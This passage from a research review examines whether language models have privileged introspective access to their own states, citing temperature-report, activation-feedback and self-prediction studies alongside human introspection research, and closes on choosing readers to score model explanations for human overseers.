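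Song and co-authors therefore propose a thicker definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This compares the model with everything an outsider could do within that limit, including running the model, whereas most experiments compare it with one particular outsider.

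The definition concerns internal states, but we can also apply its test, which compares methods by how much computation they need, to predicted answers. A developer who wants to know whether the diagnosis would change if the heart patient were over 60 could ask the model for a prediction. They could also change the age and ask for the diagnosis again, which takes about as much computation and gives the actual answer. By this standard, projection on short questions isn't privileged access, no matter how much better the target predicts its own answers than another model does.

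The target could pass the test only if a prediction took less time or compute than running the case. That might be true of a task that takes hours or a rate measured over hundreds of conversations. A prediction would also be valuable in situations that a developer can't stage. But the experiments on long replies and rates have found little self-knowledge.

### Temperature and feedback

Song and co-authors tested their view on models' reports of their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Comsa and Shanahan had counted a model as introspecting when it wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged its temperature from that sentence. Song and co-authors repeated this test with two OpenAI and two Google models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They also asked for factual or crazy sentences, and added unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) as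 subjects. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

A second experiment used sentences written at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, and compared three readers: the model that had just written the sentence, a fresh copy of that model, and a different model. The first two have the same weights, so any difference between them would come from being in the original conversation. A difference between the second and third would come from having the weights that produced the sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition, and neither being in the original conversation nor having the same weights gave an advantage.

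This is evidence that the models had no usable access to their temperature, though the test has two weaknesses. First, the writer gave its verdict at the temperature it was judging, so its verdict was more random at high settings, while the other readers ran at a temperature of 0. Second, temperature takes effect only after the last layer has computed the probabilities for the next word. A model could therefore detect it only from the resulting words, for example when they include one to which it assigns a low probability, and a fresh copy could do this equally well.

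*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard, called strict privileged access. A model has this access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. This observer can't run the model, so projection might meet this standard even where it would fail the cost test. Much depends on how accurate a guess must be to count as reliable. If an outsider can predict 80 per cent of the target's answers, there is little left that only the target could know, except on the disputed questions.

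The experiment tests whether models can control their internal states, which is harder than reporting them. It follows a neuroscience method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score.

1. The experimenters tell the model to maximize a score but to reply only with one fixed sentence.
2. A probe reads the model's activations as it writes the sentence and estimates, for example, how positive they are.
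3. The experimenters convert this estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and show it to the model, without saying what it measures.
4. The model writes the same sentence again, for 50 turns in all.

Aoki and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with sentences about sentiment, ethics and factual truth. Some sessions rewarded positive activations, others rewarded negative ones, and others gave random scores. The sentence never changed, so the model couldn't raise its score by writing more cheerful text. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the final results differed significantly in the rewarded direction, but every effect was small. Of the 45, 24 involved sentiment and only 8 involved factual truth. In the sentiment sessions at the middle layer, activations became more positive over time whether the scores rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or were random. The models therefore didn't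 show that they could reliably control their activations, although Aoki and colleagues don't conclude that they have no control.

### The same question about people

Psychologists have used a similar test on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their own judgements with general theories about what influences people, not by observing how they reached those judgements. In the paper's closest experiment to a self-prediction test, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at the interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the participants expected to meet her.

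The participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. The experimenters calculated the real influence by comparing ratings with and without each factor. Observers who had never seen a file guessed the influence from a brief description of each factor.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses (correlation) | Participants' reports and real influence (correlation) |
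|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where the observers' guesses correlated with the real influence at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same theories, which happen to be right about intelligence. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which amounts to requiring a self-prediction advantage.

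They also recognized that people can have private information without introspecting. Somebody who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only be applying a theory about why people enjoy parties, after checking that their worst enemies weren't present. An observer who didn't know who was there would explain their enjoyment less accurately, but only because the observer lacked that evidence.

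The experiment's correlations compare averages across participants, a weakness that also matters for language models. With five factors, each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages. If one woman knew that the spilled coffee had put her off and another knew that it had charmed her, averaging would remove what each knew about herself. A fairer test would measure each person's judgements many times, which is difficult with people but easy with a model.

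Later critics also questioned how general the conclusion was. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, drew on newer theories to suggest that people may report causes accurately when they process information "mindfully". He designed an experiment that varied how people approached 32 descriptions of strangers.

A commenter on the forum post *The Limits of Introspection* asked whether the few participants who do notice an influence could account for the whole difference between groups. In one experiment the post discusses, people who had taken a pill tolerated electric shocks four times as strong as others did, and three out of twelve made a connection with the pill. If only those three had been affected, they would have had to tolerate shocks 13 times as strong to produce that average. That seems unlikely, but a few participants could account for a smaller difference.

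The simulation theory of mind-reading, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed, describes projection more directly. In this theory, people predict others by using their own minds as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who imagines being in her opponent's position, chooses a move and attributes that move to the opponent. The rival view, called the theory-theory, is that people predict others from a body of knowledge about how minds work.

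In these terms, an outsider that predicts the target's answer by giving its own is simulating the target, while one that applies lessons from thousands of the target's answers is closer to using a theory. A target that projects is also simulating, with the advantage that it is its own model, so it doesn't need a special ability to introspect. An outsider with the same habits as the target can predict its answers almost as well as the target can, which is the similarity effect that Song, Mahowald and Hu found.

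Whether people simulate is still disputed. *Folk Psychology* (2011) calls the simulation theory very implausible on the evidence then available. Nisbett and Wilson's results are also hard for it to explain. In some of their studies, people predicted how they would react to a situation, and they made the same mistakes as the people who had been in it. If they had simulated their own judgement, they should have predicted the real effect. A defender could reply that a short description of the situation leaves out too much for a simulation to work.

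Language models that haven't been trained on hint removal resemble Nisbett and Wilson's participants when they misjudge whether a hint changed their answer. After this training, they behave more like simulators, because their predictions follow their current behaviour. So a model that can simulate itself won't necessarily do so when asked about its behaviour.

### What a tie leaves open

A model with privileged access may still only tie with other predictors. This can happen when the models hardly differ, as with exam accuracy in Blandfort and Pawar's study, because the few questions on which they differ give noisy results. A target that correctly predicts 12 of 20 such yes/no answers may have privileged access, but random guessing would do at least as well a quarter of the time. With 120 correct out of 200, the chance of guessing that well falls below half a per cent.

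Controlling for similarity between models may also remove what some researchers mean by access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. He doesn't think this advantage shows that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. A near-copy trained on the same data probably has many of the same abstractions, so it would share most of this access. Song, Mahowald and Hu treat a near-copy predicting the target equally well as evidence against privileged access, but Lindsey can accept the same result and say that two similar models have access to similar things.

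A model may also have information about itself and not use it. Qwen3-8B rarely predicted the effect of removing a hint correctly until Li and colleagues trained it, so a researcher who tested only the untrained model would have found no sign of the ability. But Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general one. Improvement after training therefore doesn't show that the model had self-knowledge beforehand.

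For this reason, Aoki and colleagues would count success on their feedback task as good evidence that a model can use privileged access to control its activations, but would not conclude from failure that it can't.

Still, a tie is more informative when the models can do the task. Song, Mahowald and Hu's models scored well on grammar both when asked and when judged by their probabilities, so a failure to understand the questions can't easily explain the lack of a same-model effect. In the temperature study, by contrast, no reader performed above chance.

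Researchers could also include questions to which only the target has the answer, such as the nonsense questions to which Guo and colleagues' Qwen model gave arbitrary but stable answers. If the target predicts those answers and the outsider can't, the test can detect private information. A tie on the remaining questions would then be better evidence that the target had no private information to use on them.

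### Who should read the explanation

These problems affect how researchers should score explanations. A model is a convenient reader because it is inexpensive, but a copy of the target can project its own answers onto the target, so it may predict correctly whatever the explanation contains. A high score with this reader doesn't show that the explanation would help any other reader.

Subtracting the copy's accuracy without the explanation removes the part of the score that doesn't depend on the explanation, but it doesn't correct for text that only a similar model can use. Suppose the explanation of the heart diagnosis says only that the patient has "a typical low-risk profile". The copy has learned the same associations with this phrase as the target, so it might correctly infer that the risk stops being low at age 60. A cardiologist may have a different threshold in mind and predict wrongly.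 In invented figures, the explanation could raise the copy's accuracy from 94 to 97 per cent, halving its errors, while raising a person's from only 60 to 61.

Naphade and colleagues use a game that could reveal this effect. A model receives a secret word and writes ten indirect clues, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word from them. If copies consistently guessed better from their own model's clues than from other models' clues, the clues would depend on associations that the copies share. Nearly all the models scored above 90 per cent, so the game was too easy to show much. A harder version that included human players would also test whether clues that work between copies work for people.

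An evaluator who wants explanations for human overseers should therefore exclude the target model and its close relatives from the panel of readers, as Mayne and colleagues tried to do in their swap, or report those models' scores separately. Unrelated models are better substitutes for human readers, but their judgments should still be checked against people's, since Hong and Roth's judging model often disagreed with the human participants. Training that rewards explanations for helping such a judge may produce text that helps models but not people.
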